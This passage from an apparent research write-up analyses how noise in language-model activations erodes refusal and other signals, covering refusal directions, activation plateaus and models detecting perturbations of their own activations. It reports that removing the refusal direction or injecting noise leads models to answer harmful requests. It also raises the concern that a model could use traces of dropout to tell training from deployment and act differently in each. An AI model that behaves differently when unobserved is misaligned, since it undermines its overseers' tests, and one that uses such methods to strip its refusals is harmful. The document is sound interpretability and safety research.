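Low variance can also be misleading when it is measured on ordinary text, where harmful requests are rare. If one text in a thousand is harmful, a separation of 10 adds only 0.1 to the variance. With a natural spread of 0.3, the total variance is 0.19, about a seventh of the noise variance of 1.37. Under Premise 2, noise should swamp this direction, yet the error at $c = 0.75$ is only 0.002%. Ranking directions by their variance in ordinary text can therefore give the wrong order of loss.

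In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that a probe used to tell true statements from false ones held between 0.5% and 1% of the variance at layer 25 on three tasks. The perpendicular direction with the most variance held between 28% and 36%. The truth direction's share is much smaller, but it is well above the 0.024% that each direction would hold if the variance were spread evenly across the space's 4096 dimensions. Isotropic noise is spread evenly, so a direction with 0.5% of the variance has a ratio of variance to noise about 20 times that of the average direction.

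### Many weak directions or a few strong ones

Suppose again that the shared mean holds 90% of an activation's squared length. If the activation has length 100, the informative remainder has length 31.6.

If the remainder varies evenly over all 4096 directions, its typical component is 31.6/64, or 0.49, less than half the noise's 1.17, so a reading along any one direction is unreliable. If the remainder varies in only 50 directions, its typical component along each of them is about 4.5, nearly four times the noise. Most of the information then survives, so anisotropy can protect information by concentrating it in fewer directions.

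The spectrum reported in *Learning What to Forget* falls between these extremes, with 47% of the variance in the top 50 directions. A remainder of length 31.6 with this spectrum would have a typical component of 3.1 in each of those 50 directions and 0.36 in each of the other 4046. Noise at $c = 0.75$ would preserve most of the information in the top 50 and obscure the components in the rest.

In this example, the components have to vary independently. A single difference spread thinly over many coordinates is much more robust to noise. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 0.49 in every one of the 4096 coordinates. The vector between the averages is then 31.6 long, and projecting onto its direction gives a separation of 31.6 against noise of 1.17. When the model adds up the coordinates, the differences accumulate and most of the noise cancels.

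### Rescaling after the noise

Before the next part of the model reads a noisy activation, layer normalisation restores the activation's standard length. The noise is almost perpendicular to the activation, since its projection on the activation's own direction is also only about 1.17. By Pythagoras, the noisy activation has length $\sqrt{100^2 + 75^2} = 125$. Normalisation therefore leaves every clean component smaller than it would have been without noise, by the factor

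$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}.$$

At $c = 0.75$ the factor is 0.8, at $c = 1$ it is 0.71, and at $c = 2$ it is 0.45.

The natural spread and the noise shrink by the same factor as the separation. If the cut-off shrinks with them, the error stays at 1.6%. But a trained model's weights are fixed, and its cut-off may not move.

Suppose the average reading is 20 for harmless requests and 30 for harmful ones, with a cut-off at 25. After rescaling, the averages are 16 and 24, both below the cut-off. With a spread of 1.85, about 70% of harmful requests now count as harmless. A probe refitted with a cut-off at 20 would again misclassify only 1.6% of requests, so the signal is still readable.

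The shared mean affects whether rescaling favours one class, even though it cancels out of the separation between the class averages. If the averages were −5 and 5, with a cut-off at 0, rescaling would favour neither class. If both averages are well above zero, rescaling pushes readings towards the class with the lower average. To separate this effect from the random shift, an experimenter can multiply the clean activation by 0.8 without adding noise and apply the same fixed cut-off.

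Some experiments, such as those in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), rotate the activation towards a chosen direction at constant length instead of adding noise to it. Adding perpendicular noise and then restoring the length produces the same rotation, by an angle whose tangent is the relative noise level $c$, so $c = 0.75$ corresponds to about 37 degrees. All these figures describe a linear reading at one layer, but later layers can respond nonlinearly, suppressing some perturbations and amplifying others.

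### Fresh noise and a fixed random vector

The calculations so far concern a single token. Attention combines vectors from many tokens, and its effect depends on whether each token received its own noise.

The output of an attention part is built from a weighted average of token vectors, with weights $w_j$ that sum to 1. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) derives what this does to noise in image generators, and the same algebra applies to language models. If every token has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise in the average has standard deviation

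$$s\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

Equal attention weights on 100 tokens reduce the noise from 1.17 to 0.12. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and the other 99 share the rest, the noise falls only to 1.05, so sharp attention does little to average it out. This calculation holds the weights fixed, but in a real model noise also disturbs the queries and keys that determine them.

Averaging helps only if the tokens share the signal, since it also averages out whatever distinguishes them. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) proves that training can produce suitable averaging in a simplified model. The trained attention layer pairs noisy tokens that share a pattern and outputs approximately their mean, if each pattern occurs in enough tokens. Even then, the token's own noise remains in the residual stream, because attention only adds the cleaner copy to it.

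A fixed random vector $v$ behaves differently. Because the weights sum to 1, the average of $v$ over all tokens is

$$\sum_j w_j v = v,$$

whatever the weights are. Korznikov and colleagues use this kind of noise. They add one random vector to the tokens of both the prompt and the reply at a single layer, leaving out special tokens such as the one that begins the text.

A fixed vector shifts all readings along a direction by the same amount in every prompt. The average error over many vectors is the same 1.6% as before, but a single vector causes more errors on one type of request than on the other. About one vector in 44 shifts the readings by 2.34 or more towards the harmless side. A shift of exactly 2.34 makes the model misread 9% of harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. A vector pointing the other way does the reverse. Testing one vector on many prompts therefore still gives only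 one sample of the noise. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 1,000 vectors and averaged the results.

Fresh noise can do more harm than a fixed vector during a long reply because it is redrawn at every token. For example, a harmful request might have a clean reading 3 above the cut-off, instead of the average 5. One draw at $c = 0.75$ has a 0.5% chance of pushing it across. Over 100 generated tokens, the chance that at least one draw does so is 41%. A single misread token may not change the answer, but it can alter the rest of the reply.

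### Uniform and Gaussian noise

Some experimenters draw each coordinate from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one. Uniform noise between −2.03 and 2.03 has the same standard deviation of 1.17. Along most directions, the two kinds of noise are practically indistinguishable. The projection onto a direction is a weighted sum of thousands of independent draws, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem if no small group of terms dominates it.

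Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, shows how closely projected uniform noise matches a Gaussian. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. For uniform noise projected onto a direction $u$, it is $-1.2\sum_i u_i^4$, which is about −0.0003 when $u$ is spread evenly over 4096 coordinates.

The exception is a direction that depends on one or a few coordinates. Along a single coordinate axis, uniform noise never exceeds 2.03 in size, while Gaussian noise exceeds it in 8% of draws. The choice between uniform and Gaussian noise could therefore matter for features that rely on a few extreme coordinates.

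Korznikov and colleagues instead draw a random direction and give the vector a fixed length. This hardly differs from Gaussian noise, because the length of Gaussian noise varies little. In the running example, it is 75, give or take 0.8.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

A harmful request with an average reading lies 5 above the cut-off. The shortest perturbation that reaches the cut-off is 5 long and points straight at it, which corresponds to $c = 0.05$. Random noise 75 long crosses the cut-off in only about one draw in 100,000. For it to cross in 1% of draws, $s$ has to rise to 2.15, which makes the noise 138 long. In general, for a flat boundary and a crossing probability $\varepsilon$ below one half,

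$$\frac{\text{length of random noise}}{\text{length of worst-case perturbation}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)|}.$$

With 4096 dimensions and a probability of 1%, the ratio is about 27.5.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that this ratio grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. They also measured it for a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from fives. The worst-case perturbation had an average length of 0.08, while random noise needed a length of 0.97 to change 1% of the labels. The ratio is 12, which matches the formula's value for images with 784 pixels.

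The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear model that misclassifies 1% of images when $s = 0.1$. The nearest misclassified point must then be 0.23 away, whatever the dimension. In three dimensions, the noise vector is only about 0.17 long. In the 3072 dimensions of a small colour image, it is 5.54 long, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that neural image classifiers mostly came close to the linear prediction. A model trained to resist adversarial perturbations deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

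Perturbations can also be partly random. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked a random subspace with $m$ dimensions and searched within it for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. This perturbation was about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted worst case, or ten times as long when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. In four image classifiers, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction. The prediction holds only if the boundary is close to flat, and the more random the perturbation, the flatter the boundary must be, because the perturbation has to travel farther to reach it. These tests on image classifiers don't show that the boundary between refusing and complying in a chat model is flat enough.

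Picking the strongest of many random vectors has a similar effect. Among 1,000 fixed random vectors at $c = 0.75$, the one that shifts readings farthest towards the harmless side typically shifts them by about 3.8. That vector would make the model misread 27% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 1.6% over all the vectors. A result from the strongest vector therefore overstates what random noise usually does.

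Gu and colleagues compared random noise with perturbations that followed the model's gradients, both at $c = 1$. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random noise produced harmful answers to 41% of requests, and gradient-based perturbations to 82%. Choosing the direction clearly helps, but much less than the linear picture suggests. For an activation of length 100, random noise shifts a reading by about 1.56, while a perfectly aimed perturbation shifts it by 100. If a single linear reading decided refusal and the model refused nearly every request without noise, random noise could cause a 41% failure rate only if the separation were under 1% of the activation's length. The failure rate under random noise may be this high partly because Gu and colleagues inject noise at every generation step, which gives each response many chances to fail, and report the layer with the highest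 failure rate. The noise may also disturb much more than one reading.

Most of a random perturbation probably has no immediate effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of it falls in directions to which the output does not respond, at least when the perturbation is small. If this is a share of the squared length, noise of length 75 still has a component of length 18 to 28 that can affect the output. This component is several times the worst-case length of 5, but it is spread over hundreds of directions, with only about 1.17 along each.

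### Noise shaped like the activations

An experimenter can also give the noise the same covariance as the activations, so that it is larger in the directions where the activations vary more. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) adds noise of this kind to word embeddings to protect the privacy of a text, and uses a parameter to set how far the noise departs from a spherical shape.

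With covariance-shaped noise, the ratio of noise variance to activation variance is the same in every direction. Low-variance directions lose the disadvantage on which premise 2 depends. Suppose again that the noise is 75 long and that the varying part of the activation is 31.6 long. Along each direction, the standard deviation of the noise is then 2.37 times that of the activations. In a balanced sample, the two signals from the earlier table fare as follows:

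| Noise of length 75 | Error with $\Delta = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ | Error with $\Delta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 1.6% | 34% |
| Covariance-shaped | 35% | 35% |

Switching from isotropic to covariance-shaped noise weakens the strong signal most, because the noise is then concentrated in the high-variance directions. Applying both kinds of noise to the same model would directly test the popular argument. If one behaviour fails before another under isotropic noise only because its signal has less variance, the gap should shrink or disappear under covariance-shaped noise.

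Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared isotropic and covariance-shaped perturbations in a small language model. They perturbed activations at layer 6 on about two million tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Covariance-shaped random directions changed them more than isotropic ones of the same length. Differences between pairs of real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-shaped directions, which suggests that covariance explains most of the gap between isotropic directions and real differences. The experiment measured the total change in output, so it doesn't show which signals survived.

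Isotropic noise also becomes uneven across directions as it passes through the model. A weight matrix $W$ turns noise with covariance $s^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, into noise with covariance $s^2 WW^\top$, which is uneven if $W$ amplifies some directions more than others. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) replaced the image tokens in 13 models with isotropic Gaussian vectors of the same lengths. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. Yet the leading direction of the perceptrons' outputs was almost the same for noise as for real images, with a median cosine of 0.996. The original isotropic noise stays in the residual stream, but later layers can add a response to it that is shaped much like ordinary activations.

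## Why later layers ignore some perturbations and amplify others

The linear calculation gives error rates for one reading at the layer that receives the noise. Dozens of layers may follow before the output, and each can shrink the perturbation, enlarge it or change its direction.

A layer adds an update to the residual stream, and a perturbation $\delta$ in the stream changes that update by some vector $r$. The perturbation therefore leaves the layer as $\delta + r$, with squared length

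$$\lVert \delta + r\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot r.$$

The perturbation shrinks if $r$ points mostly against $\delta$, and otherwise it grows. These changes compound over many layers. If every layer cancels 30% of a perturbation of length 10, only 0.28 remains after ten layers, but if every layer adds 10%, the length reaches 26. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives this relation in a study of reasoning models. It explains that normalisation doesn't prevent growth because the residual stream carries the whole perturbation forward, even though normalisation limits what each attention part or perceptron receives.

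In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the tokens of one sentence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vector's projection on its original direction decayed roughly exponentially through the later layers. Since the residual stream keeps whatever enters it, later layers must have written something of opposite sign. But the vector had already affected attention. When the researchers injected it at layer 2 into one of five sentences, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted towards that sentence in every trial. A perturbation can thus influence the output after its original copy has faded.

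The layers where a perturbation moves activations most need not be the ones that affect the output most. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measures both how far a perturbation moves each layer's activations and how well the output recovers when the experimenters restore that layer's clean activations. Across five models, the two measures peaked at different layers, and they were strongly anti-correlated in the two models with the clearest recovery results.

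### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region around a real activation in which small changes hardly affect the output. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for plateaus by changing the last token's activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same and rises as they differ more from the originals. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the divergence barely changed until about 40 degrees, which corresponds to a relative noise level $c$ of 0.84. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

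The comparison with artificial activations is essential because a plot of KL divergence looks flat at the start even for a model without plateaus. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a tenth of the change produces about a hundredth of the divergence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured the distance between the clean and perturbed activations after the last layer, and still found flatter plateaus around real activations than around random points with the same mean and covariance.

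Giglemiani and colleagues also built synthetic activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Even when the synthetic activations matched real ones in how often these directions occur and in the angles between them, the plateaus around them were weaker. Plateaus therefore seem to depend on the activation being one the model normally produces. Noise added at one layer may move an activation far enough from normal that it tolerates less noise at the next layer.

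Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a step towards another real activation than to a step towards a random one. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result. Lee and Heimersheim showed that a step from one activation towards another partly subtracts the original activation. This subtraction has a large effect of its own and may explain most of the difference in sensitivity.

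### Stable regions

The plateaus around similar activations can merge into a larger *stable region*. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured these regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They ran two prompts and took the last token's activation after the first layer from each, $A$ and $B$. They replaced $A$ with $A + t(B - A)$, raised $t$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, and recorded how far the final activation moved.

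The output of Qwen2-0.5B changed almost evenly along the path between two versions of a sentence about a dusty book, one ending in "mist" and the other in "dust". For pairs that called for different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the jump as the boundary between two stable regions.

They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In untrained OLMo models, the output changed almost evenly, and the jump appeared and sharpened during training. Larger models also had sharper jumps in both the OLMo family and the Qwen2 family, where sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was smoother but still clear when they interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first.

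Under the linear calculation, errors rise smoothly with noise. In a model with stable regions, the output can instead stay nearly the same until the noise reaches a boundary, then change abruptly. The boundary depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts can hide the abrupt change.

In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim report that each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary a little more. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose activation $A$ is at 0, $B$ is at 1, and each layer moves a point at $x$ to $3x^2 - 2x^3$. After four layers, a point at 0.3 has moved to 0.005, almost back to $A$. Points at 0.45 and 0.55 have moved to 0.26 and 0.74, so the distance between them has grown nearly fivefold.

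To find which part of the layer caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the output of either the attention parts or the perceptrons at its average over the interpolation. Freezing attention changed little, but freezing the perceptrons eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus. Only the last token varied in these experiments, so attention may matter more when noise reaches every token.

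### Feature-specific error correction

Plateaus may exist because models need to correct errors. According to the theory of *superposition*, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature causes small false readings along others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress the false readings but let the true ones through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this *feature-specific error correction*. If models do this, a perturbation along one feature should affect the output more than an equally long perturbation spread over several.

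They tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B, using the last token of 30 web-text prompts, each five tokens long. At layer 2, they rotated its activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\, d_\perp$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$, scaled to length 1. They measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the 30 prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which this median crosses a threshold.

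The candidate features were 33 *contrastive directions*, computed by difference-in-means on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Fourteen represent concepts, including wealth, gender and refusal, and the others represent natural and programming languages. The wealth and gender directions affect the text the model writes. Rotating towards poverty made it continue a neutral sentence with a story about a poor man, and rotating towards a mixture of poverty and female led to one about a homeless woman.

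For each pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the plateau-breaking angle along each one, and then along mixtures of the two. An angle $\varphi$ sets the mixture, from 0° for wealth alone to 90° for gender alone. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for wealth and gender, they fitted the angles $\alpha$ for the mixtures to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

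If $p = 2$, the boundary is an ellipse, and the two directions are no more special than mixtures of them. As $p$ grows, the boundary approaches a rectangle. With a rectangular boundary, a perturbation leaves the plateau only when its component along one of the two directions reaches that direction's own limit.

The fit for wealth and gender gave $p = 2.40$. If both directions had the same plateau-breaking angle, an equal mixture would need a perturbation only about 6% larger. The effect of $p$ grows with the number of features in the mixture. For $k$ perpendicular, equally sensitive features, the required perturbation is larger than for a single feature by a factor of $k^{1/2 - 1/p}$:

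| Exponent $p$ | Equal mixture of 2 features | Equal mixture of 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2.4 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.15 |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the experiment fitted only pairs. If it holds, isotropic noise would have to be noticeably longer than a perturbation along a single feature to break the plateau, because the noise spreads over many features.

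Across 318 pairs of contrastive directions, the median exponent was 2.30 and the mean 2.42. Directions from a sparse autoencoder averaged 2.28. Random directions averaged 2.03, as did the *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most. The most demanding control, differences between randomly paired activations, averaged 2.05. These differences have the covariance of real activations but no shared concept, so covariance alone can't explain the higher exponents.

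The exponent for contrastive directions also stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions in Gemma towards random ones lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.

### Why an exponent above 2 suggests error correction

With $p = 2$ and equal weights, the output depends only on the perturbation's length. A perturbation of length 1 along one feature counts as $1^2 = 1$, and one with 0.1 along each of 100 features counts as $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. With $p = 3$, the first still counts as 1, but the second counts as only $100 \times 0.1^3 = 0.1$. A network with an exponent above 2 therefore responds less to many small false readings than to one large true reading.

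When $p = 2$, unequal weights can't make the network respond more to every feature than to mixtures of features. Suppose three perpendicular features have weights of 9, 9 and 1. Any mixture of the first two also has a weight of 9, so the network responds more to that mixture than to the third feature. In general, a response with $p = 2$ has at most as many independent weights as the space has dimensions, so it can't favour every feature if there are more features than dimensions.

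Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the method to a toy network that removes Gaussian noise from its input, to check that the method detects error correction where it exists. The network has 1,024 neurons and represents between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions that had a cosine of about 0.8 with them. An exponent of 2.3 in a language model could therefore mean that the contrastive directions only approximate the true features. But the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers place little weight on the exact exponents.

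Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or that later layers may push unusual activations back towards normal ones without treating individual features differently. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 may be necessary for a feature but isn't sufficient.

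Unlike most noise tests on chat models, the experiments mainly perturb one token of a very short prompt at an early layer, although the result held at layers 5, 10 and 20. Refusal is one of the 33 directions, but the averages pool all pairs, so they don't show how sensitive the model is to refusal. Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as an exception to their findings on stable regions, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The teams measured plateaus differently, so the results need not conflict, but a model that shows plateaus in one test may not show them in another.

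### Variance and sensitivity

The exponent only compares directions with their mixtures, using a separate threshold for each pair, so it doesn't show how strongly the model responds to either direction. An exponent of about 2 for principal components, which have the most variance, therefore doesn't mean that they matter little to the model. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones, so they had to abandon a single threshold for all pairs.

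In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) measured sensitivity directly in the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions hold 90% of the variance, and found that high variance goes with low sensitivity. Each perturbation was 5% as long as a typical activation. The average KL divergence was 0.12 along the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 along eight random directions, and 6.0 along eight directions chosen because small steps along them change the predicted probabilities most.

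Which directions are best to keep depends on the model and the layer. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping the 32 directions with the most variance preserved predictions about as well as keeping the 32 that most affect the output scores. In the middle of GPT-2, keeping the high-variance directions worked better. With 64 directions kept at layer 6, perplexity was 130 for the high-variance directions and 264 for those that most affect the output scores. Quemy explains that a middle-layer activation passes through the remaining layers before the output step, and those layers use directions that the output step alone would ignore.

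Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, the direction that directly raises the predicted token's score was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variance. But when Guda removed this prediction direction and disturbed the directions along which prompts still differed most, the output changed at once, and often so did the task the model was carrying out. Disturbing the group of directions with the next most variance changed the text several tokens later and left the task intact. The high-variance directions here distinguish prompts, so they may carry more relevant information than the two dominant directions in GPT-2.

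Low-variance directions are still necessary as a group. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions in the middle layers of GPT-2. Keeping 8 of the 768 directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256, which hold about 99.9%, still raised it to 145. Most of the variance in these layers may come from a few tokens with abnormally long activation vectors, so the directions that hold 95% of it may carry little information about ordinary words.

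Salfati also added noise along each principal component in turn, scaled to 1% of the activation's length, and found that GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to all 768 components. He defines a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread widely. That doesn't follow, because multiplying very uneven variances by nearly equal sensitivities gives very uneven importance. The rise in perplexity is better evidence that the model needs its low-variance directions.

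Quemy's results suggest that rarer tokens tend to need more dimensions to predict. Across six models, perplexity stayed within 5% of the original only when he kept 70–90% of the dimensions. In GPT-2 small, 8 dimensions were enough to predict 34% of tokens adequately, but 39%, mostly rarer ones, needed more than 128.

The popular argument is right that low-variance directions hold information that noise could destroy, but its conclusion also depends on later layers being about equally sensitive to noise in every direction. In GPT-2's last layer, high-variance directions were about a fifth as sensitive as random ones, but in its middle layer, Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-shaped noise did more damage than isotropic noise. We can't infer which signal noise will destroy first from variance alone, without measuring sensitivity at the layer in question.

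### Models can recognise noise in their own activations

A model can report noise in its activations even when that noise barely changes its answer to an ordinary question. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed eight chat models two sentences, perturbed the activations of one, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. They either added Gaussian noise or applied *dropout*, which sets random coordinates to zero and scales up the rest. With a strong enough perturbation, all eight models were at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%.

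Fornasiere and colleagues asked an easy question about the content, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether the models favoured the perturbed sentence whatever the question. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

They also showed the models one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without a perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in the usable range, most did so at least 95.9% of the time. Answers to such yes-or-no questions may be unreliable, however. In earlier work on injected concepts, Hahami and colleagues found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to everything, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This shift explained all of the model's apparent success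 at detecting the injections.

In a similar control by Fornasiere and colleagues, none of the models answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general shift towards "yes" can't explain the high rates. Llama-3.1-8B was one of three models that did less well at detection. A shift towards "yes" also can't help a model locate a perturbation. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could identify which of ten sentences contained an injected concept with up to 88% accuracy, but only when the injection was in an early layer. From layer 11 onwards, accuracy was no better than chance.

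Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B could also tell dropout from noise without examples, and became more accurate as the perturbations grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward the word "dropout", so it labeled noise correctly only 14.5% of the time even at the highest perturbation strength. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it labeled noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern.

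The base version of Olmo3.1-32B located perturbations at above-chance rates, so the ability appears before any safety training. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use traces of dropout to distinguish training from deployment and behave differently in each. Noise tests have a related problem, because a model's answers could change partly in response to the noise itself, even if the noise left the signal under study intact.

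## Where refusal sits in activation space

Under premise 3, one of the three signals lies in low-variance directions, and refusal is the usual candidate. Researchers have worked extensively to find the directions that control refusal, but have published few measurements of variance and separation along them.

### One direction

The idea that refusal has its own direction comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the component along the refusal direction from the activations at every layer and token, refusals dropped sharply and the models gave harmful answers. Adding the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to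 list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each of five families, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Later work found models in which a single direction explains less of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%. The model's accuracy on questions of moral judgement also fell, from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions did not change that accuracy.

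The effect of removing the direction also depends on the layer. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it only at layer 16 of OLMo-3-7B, refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly accepted 17. Removing the direction at one layer can therefore change many decisions without pushing them all towards compliance, and noise at one layer might do the same.

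### Several directions that act as one control

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting mean activations. They looked for vectors that induce refusal when added, disable it when removed, and otherwise change the model's answers as little as possible. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was about 40% smaller when they removed these directions than when they removed the difference-in-means direction.

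Wollschläger and colleagues found *concept cones*. A concept cone consists of a set of perpendicular vectors and all their combinations with non-negative weights, and every vector in it controls refusal. Perpendicular directions can still influence each other because later layers mix them. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter test than perpendicularity, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other's effect unchanged through the layers. Several directions passed this test.

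Using more directions does not necessarily make refusal more robust to noise. Suppose refusal depends on readings along three directions, each of which fails independently 1.6% of the time. If any one correct reading is enough, refusal fails in about 0.0004% of cases. If all three must be correct, it fails in 4.7%. The directions in a cone are closer to the second case, since removing any one of them disables refusal, although removing a direction at every layer is much harsher than adding noise.

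In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those after. In later layers, the strongest component of the change in activations predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller components responded to particular framings, such as role-play. One in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and in a worked example it made a small negative contribution to the main refusal component in layer 25.

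Some of these components predicted refusal almost as well as a probe, though they were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. Pan and colleagues conclude that a probe's single direction combines several features. A noise test that tracks only that direction could miss damage to those features.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

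A cosine near 0.5 between two refusal directions is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Most of these directions run from the same average over harmless prompts to the average for one kind of refusal. If the harmless average and the averages for two kinds of refusal form an equilateral triangle, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5 even if the two kinds have nothing in common. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a lower cosine, 0.25, between the directions for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself in Gemma-2-9B.

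The behavioural evidence for a common mechanism is stronger. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Using a sparse autoencoder, they also found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds.

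Removing directions showed a clearer difference between the kinds of refusal. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people.

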